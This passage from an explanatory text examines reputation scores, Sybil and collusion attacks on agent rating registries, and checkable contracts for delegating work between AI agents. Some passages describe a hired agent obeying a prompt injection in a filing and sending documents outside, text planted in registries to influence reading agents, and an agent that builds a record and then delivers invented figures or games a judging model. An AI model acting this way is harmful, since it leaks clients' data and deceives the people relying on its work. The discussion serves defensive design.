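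Cairn, the reputation service that Chard and colleagues built, reports both a score and a confidence. It calculates confidence as $n/(n+3)$, where $n$ is the weight of the evidence. Ten fresh ratings give a confidence of 0.77, and an unrated agent has a confidence of 0. Cairn then moves the score towards 0.5 in proportion to how far the confidence falls short of 1, so 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones produce 0.69 instead of 0.75. One very bad rating of a new agent lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.46.

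The finance agent can combine other clients' reports with its own, but has reason to give them less weight. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a network in which each agent multiplies the counts it receives from others by a discount before adding them to its own. Suppose the finance agent has seen 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones, and another client reports 40 good jobs and none bad. At a discount of 0.1, the report adds 4 good jobs and raises the score from 0.75 to 0.81. Without the discount, the report would outweigh the finance agent's own experience and raise the score to 0.94.

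### EigenTrust

A fixed discount is the same for every stranger. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, weight each rater's ratings by that rater's own reputation. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where some participants uploaded fake files.

Each agent $i$ first subtracts its bad dealings with agent $j$ from its good ones to get $s_{ij}$. It sets negative results to zero and divides by its total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1:

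$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

This prevents an agent from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. The reputation $t_j$ of agent $j$ is then the trust it receives, weighted by the reputation of each agent that gives it:

$$t_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i$$

Every reputation depends on the others, so the algorithm starts with equal reputations and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing.

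Take three agents, A, B and C, that sometimes hire one another and rate the work they receive:

- A has a balance of 6 good dealings with B and 2 with C, so it gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C.
- B has had only good dealings with A and mostly bad ones with C, so it gives all its trust to A.
- C has had good dealings with B and has never hired A, so it gives all its trust to B.

If every rater counted equally, B would lead with 1.75 units of trust, against 1 for A and 0.25 for C. The first round of the algorithm gives the same order, with 0.58 for B, 0.33 for A and 0.08 for C. In later rounds, C's rating of B loses weight because C has little trust. The values settle at 4/9 for A, 4/9 for B and 1/9 for C. A catches up with B because A's only supporter is highly trusted, while part of B's support comes from C.

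The full algorithm also gives some trust to a few agents that the designers consider reliable from the start:

$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is agent $j$'s share of this initial trust, and $a$ sets how much that trust counts. If A is the only pre-trusted agent and $a$ is 0.2, A rises to 0.51, B falls to 0.39 and C to 0.10. Kamvar and colleagues consider this term essential because it ensures that the calculation converges, and because it weakens groups of agents that praise only each other. It also requires somebody to choose whom to trust before there is a record.

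In their simulations, fake files stayed at around 10% of downloads even when malicious participants acting independently made up as much as 70% of the network. Well-behaved participants also sent a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. Raters who coordinate their lies are a harder problem, as the next section explains.

EigenTrust ranks agents but does not estimate how often they succeed. All reputations add up to 1, so two agents with equal values could both be excellent or both mediocre. For the filings, a Beta score of 0.75 gives a rough estimate of the share of jobs that go well, while an EigenTrust value of 0.44 only shows how an agent compares with the others in the network. EigenTrust also treats bad experience like no experience. In the example, B gives C zero trust after bad dealings, and C gives A zero trust because it has never hired A.

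### What a score leaves out

A single score combines jobs that may have little in common. Suppose the agent with 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones did the good ones on invoices and the bad ones on filings. Its overall score is 0.75, but its score for filings alone is 0.25. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation system for agents that debate a question together, is based on the observation that the reliability of language-model agents depends heavily on the task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a context. The drawback is that each context has less evidence behind it, and two jobs on filings are a weak basis for predicting the next one.

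The age of feedback also matters. Jøsang and Ismail multiply all earlier feedback by a forgetting factor each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the agent scores 0.79 if its two failures came first and 0.66 if they came last. Cairn instead halves the weight of evidence every three days. A score of 0.69 from ten fresh ratings falls to 0.63 after three days without new ratings and to almost 0.5 after a month. This suits an online service that may break overnight, but it works less well for annual filings, because an extractor that did excellent work last season would look like a newcomer.

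The stakes of past jobs also matter. If the 8 good jobs were worth a dollar each and the 2 bad ones 20 dollars each, weighting feedback by value, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.18. They recount an attempt by three men to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 US dollars. Two of the men had built up good ratings by rating each other and through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. Gatta and colleagues use an economic model to explain why small honest jobs are poor evidence about a large one. A better reputation attracts more valuable work, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could gain.

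The finance agent should therefore ask which jobs a score is based on, when they were done, and for how much. If it searches for bad reports and finds none, it should remember that the search may have missed them. Chard and colleagues tested whether searching with a description of a task would find the tool or data source that an agent had used for it. The right one appeared among the first five results in only 34% of searches when its record was mostly negative, compared with 72% for the rest.

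### When the model behind the name changes

An agent's reputation is attached to its name, but its work depends on its model, instructions and tools. An operator can replace any of these overnight and keep the same name, card and ratings, whereas a human contractor's skills rarely change so abruptly.

There is evidence of such changes among services that sell access to models. *AgentProv* (2026) describes an audit in which Gao and colleagues compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Llama models with those of a reference copy, and flagged 11 whose outputs no longer matched. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 45.8% of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check, and some resellers had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These figures concern access to models, not finished agents, but an agent's operator may buy from such a reseller without knowing that the model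 has changed.

An endpoint's behaviour can change without fraud by the provider. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how a provider's ordinary changes can cause this while the label stays the same and the provider still regards the endpoint as the same model. The paper also cites earlier work that found software-only checks unreliable against subtle substitutions.

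*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that does better on part of this problem. The method measures how unlikely an endpoint's answers would be if they came from the promised model, and counts the most unlikely ones. It first adjusts for differences in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because honest providers run the same model in slightly different ways. It detected endpoints that sent 10% of requests to another model, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints in the test, which covered two model families.

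The finance agent cannot easily run such an audit, because it receives 40 revenue figures rather than the model's raw text. *AgentProv* notes the same obstacle for services that return only structured actions. The outside agent's operator can more easily check its supplier.

Under Mittal's scheme, every declared model change cancels earlier evidence and forces a new test. This is safe but severe, since most updates probably improve the agent and may not change how carefully its operator handles documents. It also gives operators a reason not to declare updates. A milder rule would keep a quarter of the old evidence. The score of the agent with 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones would then fall from 0.75 to 0.67, and new results would soon outweigh the old ones. The finance agent can also mix a few filings with known answers into every job, which might reveal an undeclared change.

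### Newcomers

A new agent has no record, and without a record it may never get the work that would create one. The simplest rule, always choosing the most trusted agent, makes this worse. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network of 20 honest participants that followed this rule. One participant was on course to handle virtually every request it could answer. A different participant led in each run, so the lead came from early luck rather than better files.

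Choosing in proportion to reputation spread the work much more evenly, and in the simulations it kept out fake files just as well. Newcomers to EigenTrust start with zero reputation, so they would still get no work under this rule. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserved a 10% chance of selection for participants with no reputation.

Giving low-rated agents some work also keeps the shared record accurate. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that always gave wrong answers and measured how well each selection rule exposed them, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing a bad agent and flagging a good one. F1 was 1.00 when clients chose at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to reputation. It fell to 0.07 when clients accepted only agents above fixed minimums for score and confidence, because the bad agents got no work and therefore no ratings. F1 doesn't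 measure how much bad work each rule let through, so a single client may still be right to use a strict filter. But if every client uses one, newcomers can't get work, because an unrated agent has a confidence of zero.

When new identities are easy to get, a generous starting score for newcomers lets agents escape a bad record. An agent with 2 good jobs and 8 bad ones has a Beta score of 0.25, but it returns to 0.5 if its operator registers it again under a new name. Starting newcomers at zero removes this reward, but it penalizes honest newcomers for the behaviour of agents that discard their names. Gatta and colleagues conclude that reputation deters cheating only if an agent would lose more from losing its reputation than it would gain by cheating, which requires that a new identity be hard to get or a good record slow to rebuild.

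A delegator can limit the first job it gives to an agent with no record. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents that have earned little trust work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, and gain freedom as their record grows. The finance agent could give a newcomer five of the 40 filings for 2.50 dollars and have a clerk check every figure. An attestation from an evaluator the company already knows could justify a larger first job. The cap and the clerk's check work the same way whether the newcomer is really new or has just changed its name.

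## How ratings between agents are faked, and what defences cost

A score is reliable only if the ratings behind it are, and an operator who gets more work from a higher score has a reason to fake them. Suppose the outside agent has 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones, so its Beta score (the share of good outcomes after adding one of each kind) is 0.75. Its operator can raise that score by inventing clients or by trading praise with another operator. The operator can also abandon the agent's name and start again under a new one, or have the agent behave well until it is offered a job valuable enough to justify cheating.

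### Invented clients and colluding ones

Sybil identities are multiple false identities that one party runs to gain influence. The outside agent's operator might open twenty accounts and post a good rating from each, which would look like twenty satisfied clients to anyone who counts ratings. The same accounts can post bad ratings of a competitor. Requiring more raters before trusting a score doesn't stop this, because the operator can open more accounts. How well a defence works depends on how much each extra rating costs the operator.

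In collusion, separate operators agree to rate each other well. This is harder to detect because each account belongs to a different business and may have real customers. EigenTrust, which weights each rating by the rater's own reputation, limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example with A as the pre-trusted agent, C ended up with a reputation of 0.10. Suppose C stops rating B and gives all its trust to a partner, D, which does the same in return. C's reputation rises to 0.21, and D, which nobody else has ever hired, gets 0.17. The trust that A gives C now circulates between the partners. Without a pre-trusted agent, C and D would eventually hold all the trust in the network.

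### Discarded names

An operator can also drop a name that has collected bad ratings and start again under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this with a game in which many players repeatedly meet strangers, choose whether to cooperate, and can change their names for free. If players welcome newcomers, a player can cheat, change its name and be welcomed again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players treat them badly until they have built up a record. Players then have a reason to protect the names they have, because anyone who takes a new one is treated as a newcomer again.

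Honest newcomers pay that cost too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Suppose an extraction agent must do ten small jobs at a loss of 3 dollars each before anyone offers it a 20-dollar job. Stealing the 20 dollars and starting again under a new name would lose money, because the new name costs 30 dollars to build up. But every honest newcomer also loses 30 dollars before its first normal job. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no convention achieves significantly more cooperation than making newcomers pay in this way.

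Another defence is to change the rules about names, for example by charging newcomers an entry fee. The fee lets others trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out participants who would earn too little to recover it. An authority could instead give each participant one free name that it never replaces, using encryption to keep the name separate from the person's identity. For AI agents, that name would have to belong to the operator, because one operator can start a thousand agents in an afternoon.

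### A good record spent on one job

The last method needs no false ratings. Suppose an extraction agent honestly completes 18 one-dollar jobs, which gives it a Beta score of 0.95. A client then pays it 200 dollars for a job, and it returns invented figures. Its score falls only to 0.90, and after three such thefts it is still 0.83. Weighting ratings by the value of the job would expose the agent sooner, but only after the first theft and only if the client notices that the figures are false.

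The dues in the previous example don't prevent this either. They make a name worth 30 dollars, which is enough to protect a 20-dollar job but not a 200-dollar one.

### The ERC-8004 registries

Most rating services keep their data private, so outsiders cannot measure how much of it is fake. ERC-8004 is an exception because it stores ratings on public blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain. Anyone can add entries for a fee, and nobody can delete them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* (August 2025) as an extension of A2A, which they said assumed trust between the agents it connected.

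The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings, and the validation registry is for the results of independent checks. Researchers who examined the system in May 2026 found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on a main network, so ratings were the main evidence about an agent's work.

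In the early drafts, an agent had to authorise a client before that client could rate it. This would keep strangers from posting bad ratings, but an operator could authorise its own false clients and refuse critics. According to a later draft published by Ethereum, Sybil attacks remain possible, and other services are expected to filter reviewers. In the deployed version, any account except those registered as the agent's owner or operator may rate an agent, and an operator can get around that rule by opening another account.

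An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell. The ratings are attached to the identity number, so a buyer gets the agent's record without having done the work that earned it. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent may not produce the same results after it is sold, which would make its old ratings misleading.

The registry returns a plain average of the ratings from whichever reviewers the client selects. It has no official score and sets no common scale, so some reviewers enter a mark out of 100, while others enter 1 for "reachable" or an amount of revenue in dollars. Since the registry accepts almost any number, one rating can move an average as far as its author likes. If the outside agent has ten ratings that average 75, a single rating of 240 raises the average to 90. Ratings can also be negative. The most-rated agent on the three blockchains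 had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

### What the ratings looked like in May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. Their data run from the registries' deployment on each chain, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May. By then the registries held 173,473 agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

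To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each reviewer's account back to its source. A new account needs this payment from another account because it must use the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. They grouped reviewers whose money came from the same original account, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains. They didn't count smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as funders, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

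They then removed every rating from the flagged reviewers and checked which agents had any left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
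| Median cost of posting one rating, in dollars | 0.055 | 0.0042 | 0.0027 |

The last row shows how cheaply the outside agent's operator could improve the agent's record. Twenty false good ratings would cost about 5 cents on Base or about $1.10 on Ethereum. They would bring the record to 28 good ratings and 2 bad, and raise the agent's Beta score from 0.75 to 0.91. The score would also look more reliable, because the standard deviation of the estimate would fall from 0.12 to 0.05. The operator wouldn't need twenty accounts, since Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

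The extraction job pays 20 dollars, about 370 times what the attack costs on Base. Most agents on Base handle less than 20 dollars. Among those whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median amount received was 70 cents and the mean was 16.74 dollars.

### How sure the flagging is

Accounts with a shared source of funds may belong to different people. People who buy their first coins at an exchange often receive them from the same exchange account. That account is usually an ordinary account rather than a smart contract, so the funding rule could group strangers unless the analysis filters out exchanges. A company that sets up accounts for its customers could have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues appropriately describe the groups as candidates for coordinated campaigns.

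The behaviour of some groups makes coordination much more likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and gave a score of 70 in 73.2% of them. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything afterwards. Xiong and colleagues found this group by tracing the contract's operator. The funding rule excludes smart contracts and would miss such a group, so it can undercount as well as overcount.

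Coordinated ratings aren't always bought praise. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score of agents that still had ratings by 11 points, as it would if the flagged reviewers had inflated scores. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised the median by 9.1 points, and on Base the median barely changed. The flagged reviewers on Base had rated 11,618 agents that had no link to a description file, which looks more like a program working through a list than a campaign for particular agents.

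The ratings with a claimed proof of payment are the hardest to interpret. Base had 770 of them, and the funding rule flagged 713, or 92.6%, the same share as among ratings without proof. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof is no sign of a genuine rating, since the registry never checks it. However, 669 of the proofs contain a code that leads to a real payment, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cite real payments. The reviewers may have paid themselves or copied someone else's code, but some may be real clients whom the rule flagged by mistake.

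There is a case against using these ratings even without the flagging. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the type of payment that agents there normally use. Some may have used a free service or paid from another account, but the finance agent can't tell. It is safest to read the 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% as the proportions of reviewers who share a source of funds, of whom a large but unknown number are fraudulent.

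### Why simple repairs stay cheap to defeat

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the registry. One is to limit ratings to a fixed range, which would block the single rating of 240. The outside agent's operator would then need 15 ratings of 100 to raise the agent's average from 75 to 90, at a cost of 4 cents on Base. Another change is to use the median instead of the average. With ten honest ratings on record, eleven false ones would control the median, at a cost of about 3 cents. Both changes increase the number of false ratings an attacker needs, but the total cost remains trivial.

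If each rating requires a verified payment, an operator can still fake ratings by paying its own agent from a second account. It gets the money back and loses only the transaction fee. At a fee of 1.7 cents, twenty such payments cost 34 cents. Limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder would force the attacker to find separate sources of money, but it would also reduce the influence of honest clients who use the same exchange.

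A fee or deposit that grows with the value of the job would directly raise the price of an attack. It would also affect honest newcomers with little money in the same way as the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick discuss.

### Anduin

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that an attacker can raise only by giving money to someone else. The score is based on records of payments made through x402, not on ratings. x402 is a standard that lets an agent pay for an online service as part of an ordinary web request. The calculation starts from the buyer's own past purchases.

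Suppose the finance agent has paid a translation agent 4 dollars in the last 90 days and now needs an extraction agent. The calculation works as follows:

1. List the providers that the finance agent has already paid. Here that is only the translation agent.
2. Find other buyers that have paid the same provider. One has paid the translation agent 8 dollars and another has paid it 1 dollar.
3. See which other providers those buyers have paid. Both have used the same extraction agent, and again one paid 8 dollars and the other 1 dollar.
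4. Treat each amount as the capacity of a pipe, and work out how much could flow from the finance agent through the translation agent and the two buyers to the extraction agent. The result is the extraction agent's score.

In the basic version the score is 4, because only 4 dollars can leave the finance agent. This version is strict but often cannot separate candidates, and in the tests it produced ties for 78% of buyers. A second version calculates the flow through each buyer separately and adds the results, giving 4 + 1 = 5. The third version multiplies the capacity of the finance agent's own pipe by the number of buyers that connect it to the candidate, which raises the capacity to 8 dollars and the score to 8. Ramji and colleagues judged this version the best compromise between accuracy and resistance to attack.

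Suppose the operator of a rival extraction agent creates 100 false buyers that each pay the rival 1,000 dollars. The money returns to the operator, so the payments cost only fees. But they don't raise the rival's score, because the false buyers have never paid the translation agent and no pipe connects them to the finance agent. To connect them, the operator must have each one buy something from the translation agent. If each spends 10 cents there, the operator gives up 10 dollars and the rival's score can reach at most 10.

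The same limit holds for all three versions. If an attacker spends $m$ dollars at providers that the buyer already uses, then

$$\text{score of the attacker's agent} \le m$$

Every route to the attacker's agent passes through the payments that false buyers made to those providers, so those payments limit the total flow, however many false buyers there are. The attack is still possible, since a score of 10 beats the honest agent's 8, but it now costs more when the score to beat is higher.

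Ramji and colleagues tested the method on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They compared it with a similarity rule that counts how many buyers with a provider in common have also paid the candidate. The rule ignores how much each buyer paid, so it is easy to defeat with false buyers who each make a tiny payment. Taking first place in the recommendations of all 813 test buyers cost $358 under the similarity rule (0.9% of what those buyers had spent) and $8,259 under the third version of Anduin (20%).

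The extra protection reduced accuracy only slightly. With the settings used to measure attack costs, Anduin's top-ranked provider was the one chosen next by 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% for the similarity rule and 3.7% for a ranking by number of paying customers.

### What the 20% leaves out

The 20% is the cost of capturing every test buyer at once, and an attacker can choose easier targets. Taking first place in the largest buyer's list cost 291 dollars, or 2.3% of the 12,612 dollars that buyer had spent. Getting into the top 25 for all 813 buyers cost 554 dollars, or 1.3% of their spending. This second figure is the relevant one if the finance agent uses the ranking only to draw up a shortlist. Ramji and colleagues count all the money the attacker pays honest providers as lost, but the attacker receives services in return, so one that needs translations anyway loses less.

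The limit on the score also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. Suppose the finance agent once paid 5 dollars to a currency converter that the attacker runs. Each false buyer can then send 5 dollars to the converter and 5 to the attacker's extraction agent, and the attacker receives all of it. In the second version of the score, this adds 5 points for about 3 cents in fees, and the attacker can repeat it with any number of false buyers. The basic version is less vulnerable because the flow can never exceed the 5 dollars that the finance agent paid.

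Anduin's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts the next purchase, not whether the work was good. A client who paid for invented revenue figures leaves the same record as a satisfied one until it stops coming back. Counting repeat business seems to help. When Ramji and colleagues counted the separate days on which a buyer paid a provider, first-place accuracy rose to 25.5%. They left this version out of their main cost estimates because they couldn't put a price on the days an attacker would have to wait.

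The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker, so it does not cover an agent that builds a good record and then cheats. Such an agent has real clients, and their payments support its score. New providers have no score until a buyer connected to the finance agent has paid them, so the defence again puts some of the burden on honest newcomers.

The evidence also covers a small part of the market. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and 813 of those tried a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. The method may work differently for the many buyers who did not return. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle therefore has a commercial interest in a reputation system built on those payments.

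### AgentValve

Anduin makes it expensive to reach the top of a list, but it doesn't limit what a buyer pays the agent at the top. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits that payment. Each agent states how much money it trusts another agent with. If the finance agent trusts the translation agent for 20 dollars or more, say 30, and the translation agent trusts an extraction agent for 20, the finance agent can pay the extraction agent up to 20 dollars along that path.

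When the finance agent pays the 20 dollars, the system reserves that amount of trust on both links so that no other payment can rely on it. If the finance agent reports good work, the system releases the reserved trust and creates a direct link worth another 20 dollars. A neutral report only releases the reserved trust, and a bad report removes it permanently.

At any moment, honest agents can lose no more to an attacker than the total trust they extend to its agents. Creating more agents doesn't raise this limit, because the new ones receive trust only from the attacker. Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 Sybil identities, and the limit stayed the same. Under two ordinary policies, one that added up positive ratings and one that added up payment values, the possible loss grew 10,000-fold. This contrast follows from how they set up the test, so the proof supports the limit more strongly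 than the experiment does.

The first links come from agents the designers assume are honest, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. A new provider can buy a link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. An agent that pays 20 dollars to enter and then steals 20 dollars gains nothing. Honest newcomers must also pay the fee, which is another form of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee.

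The limit caps possible losses at any one moment, not the total over time. If the finance agent doesn't notice the invented figures before the deadline for feedback, the system treats its silence as neutral and releases the trust, so the thief can use it again. Good reports also increase the limit. Ten honest jobs at 20 dollars each create 200 dollars of direct trust, which the agent can then exploit in a single job. AgentValve therefore slows an agent that builds a record in order to cheat, but doesn't stop it.

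A malicious buyer can also destroy trust by falsely reporting bad work. It first pays an honest agent, then uses the trust it gains to route further payments through other agents, and its false reports destroy the trust along those routes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trust destroyed is at most a fixed multiple of what the buyer has paid to honest agents. The multiple is five if paths can have up to six links.

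The system can also block honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments on it. Even with the loosest settings they reported, only half went through. In 44 cases, the network did not contain enough trust to support the payment by any route. Nearly all payments succeeded in larger artificial networks with more links, but the finance agent would have to join an existing market, which may have fewer links.

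Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents in fees. That would be at most about 1% of the 20-dollar extraction job, but at least four times the median payment in Anduin's data, which was 1 cent.

### What a sound record cannot prevent

Suppose the outside agent's record is genuine. Every rating came from a paying client, the finance agent's usual providers share customers with it, and there is enough trust to cover the 20 dollars. Then the outside agent falls for a prompt injection in one of the filings and sends the folder's contents to an outside address. Its record still accurately describes its earlier jobs, and the next client will see the same high score until somebody discovers the leak.

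A public registry can help such text spread. Strangers write the agents' descriptions and clients' comments, and the finance agent's model may read them while choosing a delegate. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer who runs an agent registry warns that planted text on a blockchain stays there permanently and can affect every agent that reads it. The post proposes the developer's own fixes and gives no measurements, but the permanence follows from how blockchains work.

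The finance agent could ignore all free text in the registry and choose by numbers alone, but the agent it hires would still have to read the filings. AgentValve would limit the payment at risk to 20 dollars, but it could not control where the outside agent sends the documents.

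## Writing terms that a machine can check

The finance agent could hire the outside agent with a single line: "Get the revenue figures from these 40 filings by 18:00, for no more than 20 dollars." An experienced bookkeeper would know what to do, but software that has to accept or reject the result needs more detail. The request doesn't specify which revenue figure the company wants, which time zone the deadline is in, or whether the company still pays if three filings are unreadable.

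In March 2026, Prakash published a format for stating such terms, as part of the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), a set of rules for messages between agents. The delegator attaches the contract to the message that submits the task. For the filings, it could look like this:

```
{
  "contract_id": "filings-001",
  "objective": "Extract annual revenue from the 40 filings in /filings",
  "success_criteria": ["one row per filing",
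                       "a valid number in every row"],
  "policy": {
    "failure_policy": "fail_closed",
    "budget": {"max_cost_usd": 20},
    "safety_constraints": ["read only the /filings folder"],
    "max_delegation_depth": 2
  },
  "deadline": "2026-10-07T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The "Z" stands for UTC, so filling in the deadline also sets the time zone. Prakash's example has no separate fields for the inputs, the output format or the permitted actions, so they appear here as plain text under other headings, while the table gives each its own row.

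| Field | Term for the filings | Who can check it, and when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Annual revenue for each firm | A person at the company, before and after the work | What the company needs the figures for |
| Inputs | 40 readable documents | Both agents' software, before the work | A list of files, with a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) for each |
| Output format | File name, revenue and page number in each row | The finance agent's software, on delivery | The delivered table |
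| Success criteria | 40 rows with valid numbers that match the filings | Software for the rows, a clerk for the match, on delivery | The delivered table and the filings |
| Budget | At most 20 dollars | The payment service, before each payment | The amount requested and the amount already paid |
| Deadline | 18:00 UTC | The finance agent's software, on delivery | The company's own clock |
| Permitted actions | Reading one folder | The file server, at each request | The credential and the requested file |
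| Further delegation | Sub-agents may help but may not hire others | The company's credential service, when a sub-agent asks for access | The request for a credential |
| Response to failure | Reject the table, withhold payment, keep the output for inspection | The finance agent's software, when a check fails | The results of the other checks |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The file server records which files the outside agent opens but not what the agent does with the text. The credential service detects a sub-agent only if that sub-agent needs its own access. If the outside agent reads the filings itself and pastes them into a message to another agent, the company has only the outside agent's own report of who did the work and how it split the budget.

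A drafter can grade each term by how strictly the system enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that call language models, uses three levels: prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound. An instruction to read only one folder is prompt-only. It becomes code-checked if a program inspects each request, and capability-bound if the agent's credential gives access only to that folder. The study also distinguishes the contract a task needs from the one the code enforces. For the filings, comparing the two would show that the company needs an enforced limit on access but has only a sentence in the safety constraints.

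The company also needs terms for its own finance agent. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) uses "delegation contract" to mean an internal record of what an agent may do on the organisation's behalf, not a legal agreement. The record covers the agent's purpose and permissions, the evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop and ask a person, how independently it may act, and when someone must reapprove these terms. In Holmström's example, a billing agent may send a standard reply about an invoice once it has matched the ledger, but it may not waive a fee. A similar record could let the finance agent sign extraction contracts for up to 20 dollars and require a person's approval before it pays a new bank account.

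### Three kinds of success criteria

A program can check some criteria using only the delivered table. It can count the rows, confirm that each file name appears once, and reject a revenue entry that is not a number. These checks take a fraction of a second, and the outside agent can run the same program before it delivers. However, they cannot distinguish an invented figure from a correct one.

Someone has to compare a figure with the filing to find out whether it is correct. This takes time, so the contract may call for checking only a sample. If 4 of the 40 figures are wrong, a random sample of 10 misses all of them 30% of the time, and a sample of 20 misses them 5% of the time. The company should draw the sample after delivery, because an outside agent that knew which filings the clerk would open could be careful with only those.

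Other criteria are matters of judgement. If the company also wants a "useful" summary of the filings, no program can test for usefulness and no source contains the right answer, but the parties can still agree on a judge. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that lets an action run only with a proof that it follows the agreed terms. The paper calls such a judge an "expert", which is a procedure that the parties fix at signing, such as a particular model with a particular prompt. The expert's verdict counts as the truth for that contract. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels that the expert rates at least 7 out of 10. The system records each rating, so asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence returns the same answer.

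A fixed judge makes the outcome more predictable but not necessarily right. A hotel's description can earn a high rating by its wording alone, and the outside agent could likewise word its summary to get a high rating from the judging model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert on borderline and hostile examples before signing, and limiting how often an agent may seek a better verdict. A drafter can also reduce the need for judgement by using specific criteria. "Name the five firms whose revenue fell most, with page references" is easier to check than "useful", though a summary can meet that criterion and still miss what the reader wanted to know.

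Some checks are inconclusive. If filing 12 is a faint scan, the clerk cannot tell whether its figure is right. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, therefore allows three verdicts: pass, fail and indeterminate. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves it out of the success rate and reports it separately.

The LDP contract above requires a valid number in every row, so an honest agent that cannot read the scan of filing 12 breaches the contract, while an agent that invents a number gets paid. Song's method avoids this by distinguishing missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. It treats zero revenue, a search that found nothing and a file that failed to open as different results, and the agent may not record a failed lookup as zero. For the filings, each row could contain either a number or "not found" with a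 reason. The contract would then need a limit on "not found" entries, or a price per figure, so that the agent doesn't skip every difficult filing.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer introduced for ordinary software, makes the caller responsible for the preconditions and the component responsible for the postconditions and invariants. This division shows who is at fault when something goes wrong. If the company put only 38 documents in the folder, it broke the precondition, and the outside agent isn't obliged to return 40 figures. If all 40 were there and the output is missing two rows, the outside agent broke the postcondition.

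*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies a related form, the assume-guarantee contract, to an agent's sequence of tool calls. The agent's guarantees hold only if its environment meets the stated assumptions. The contract also distinguishes an obligation that the agent has broken from one that it hasn't met yet. A missing row is unfinished work until 18:00, because the outside agent can still deliver it, and a breach after that. Opening the payroll folder is a breach at any hour, because the agent can't undo it later.

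Meyer's method suits ordinary code, which usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may read a table correctly once and misread it the next time. Song makes two changes to allow for this. The contract describes a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one exact answer, and the agent passes a test case only if it succeeds in all of $k$ repeated trials. An agent that reads a difficult filing correctly 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so repeated trials reveal unreliability that a single trial would probably miss. Song illustrates the method with two case studies, neither of which is a controlled experiment.

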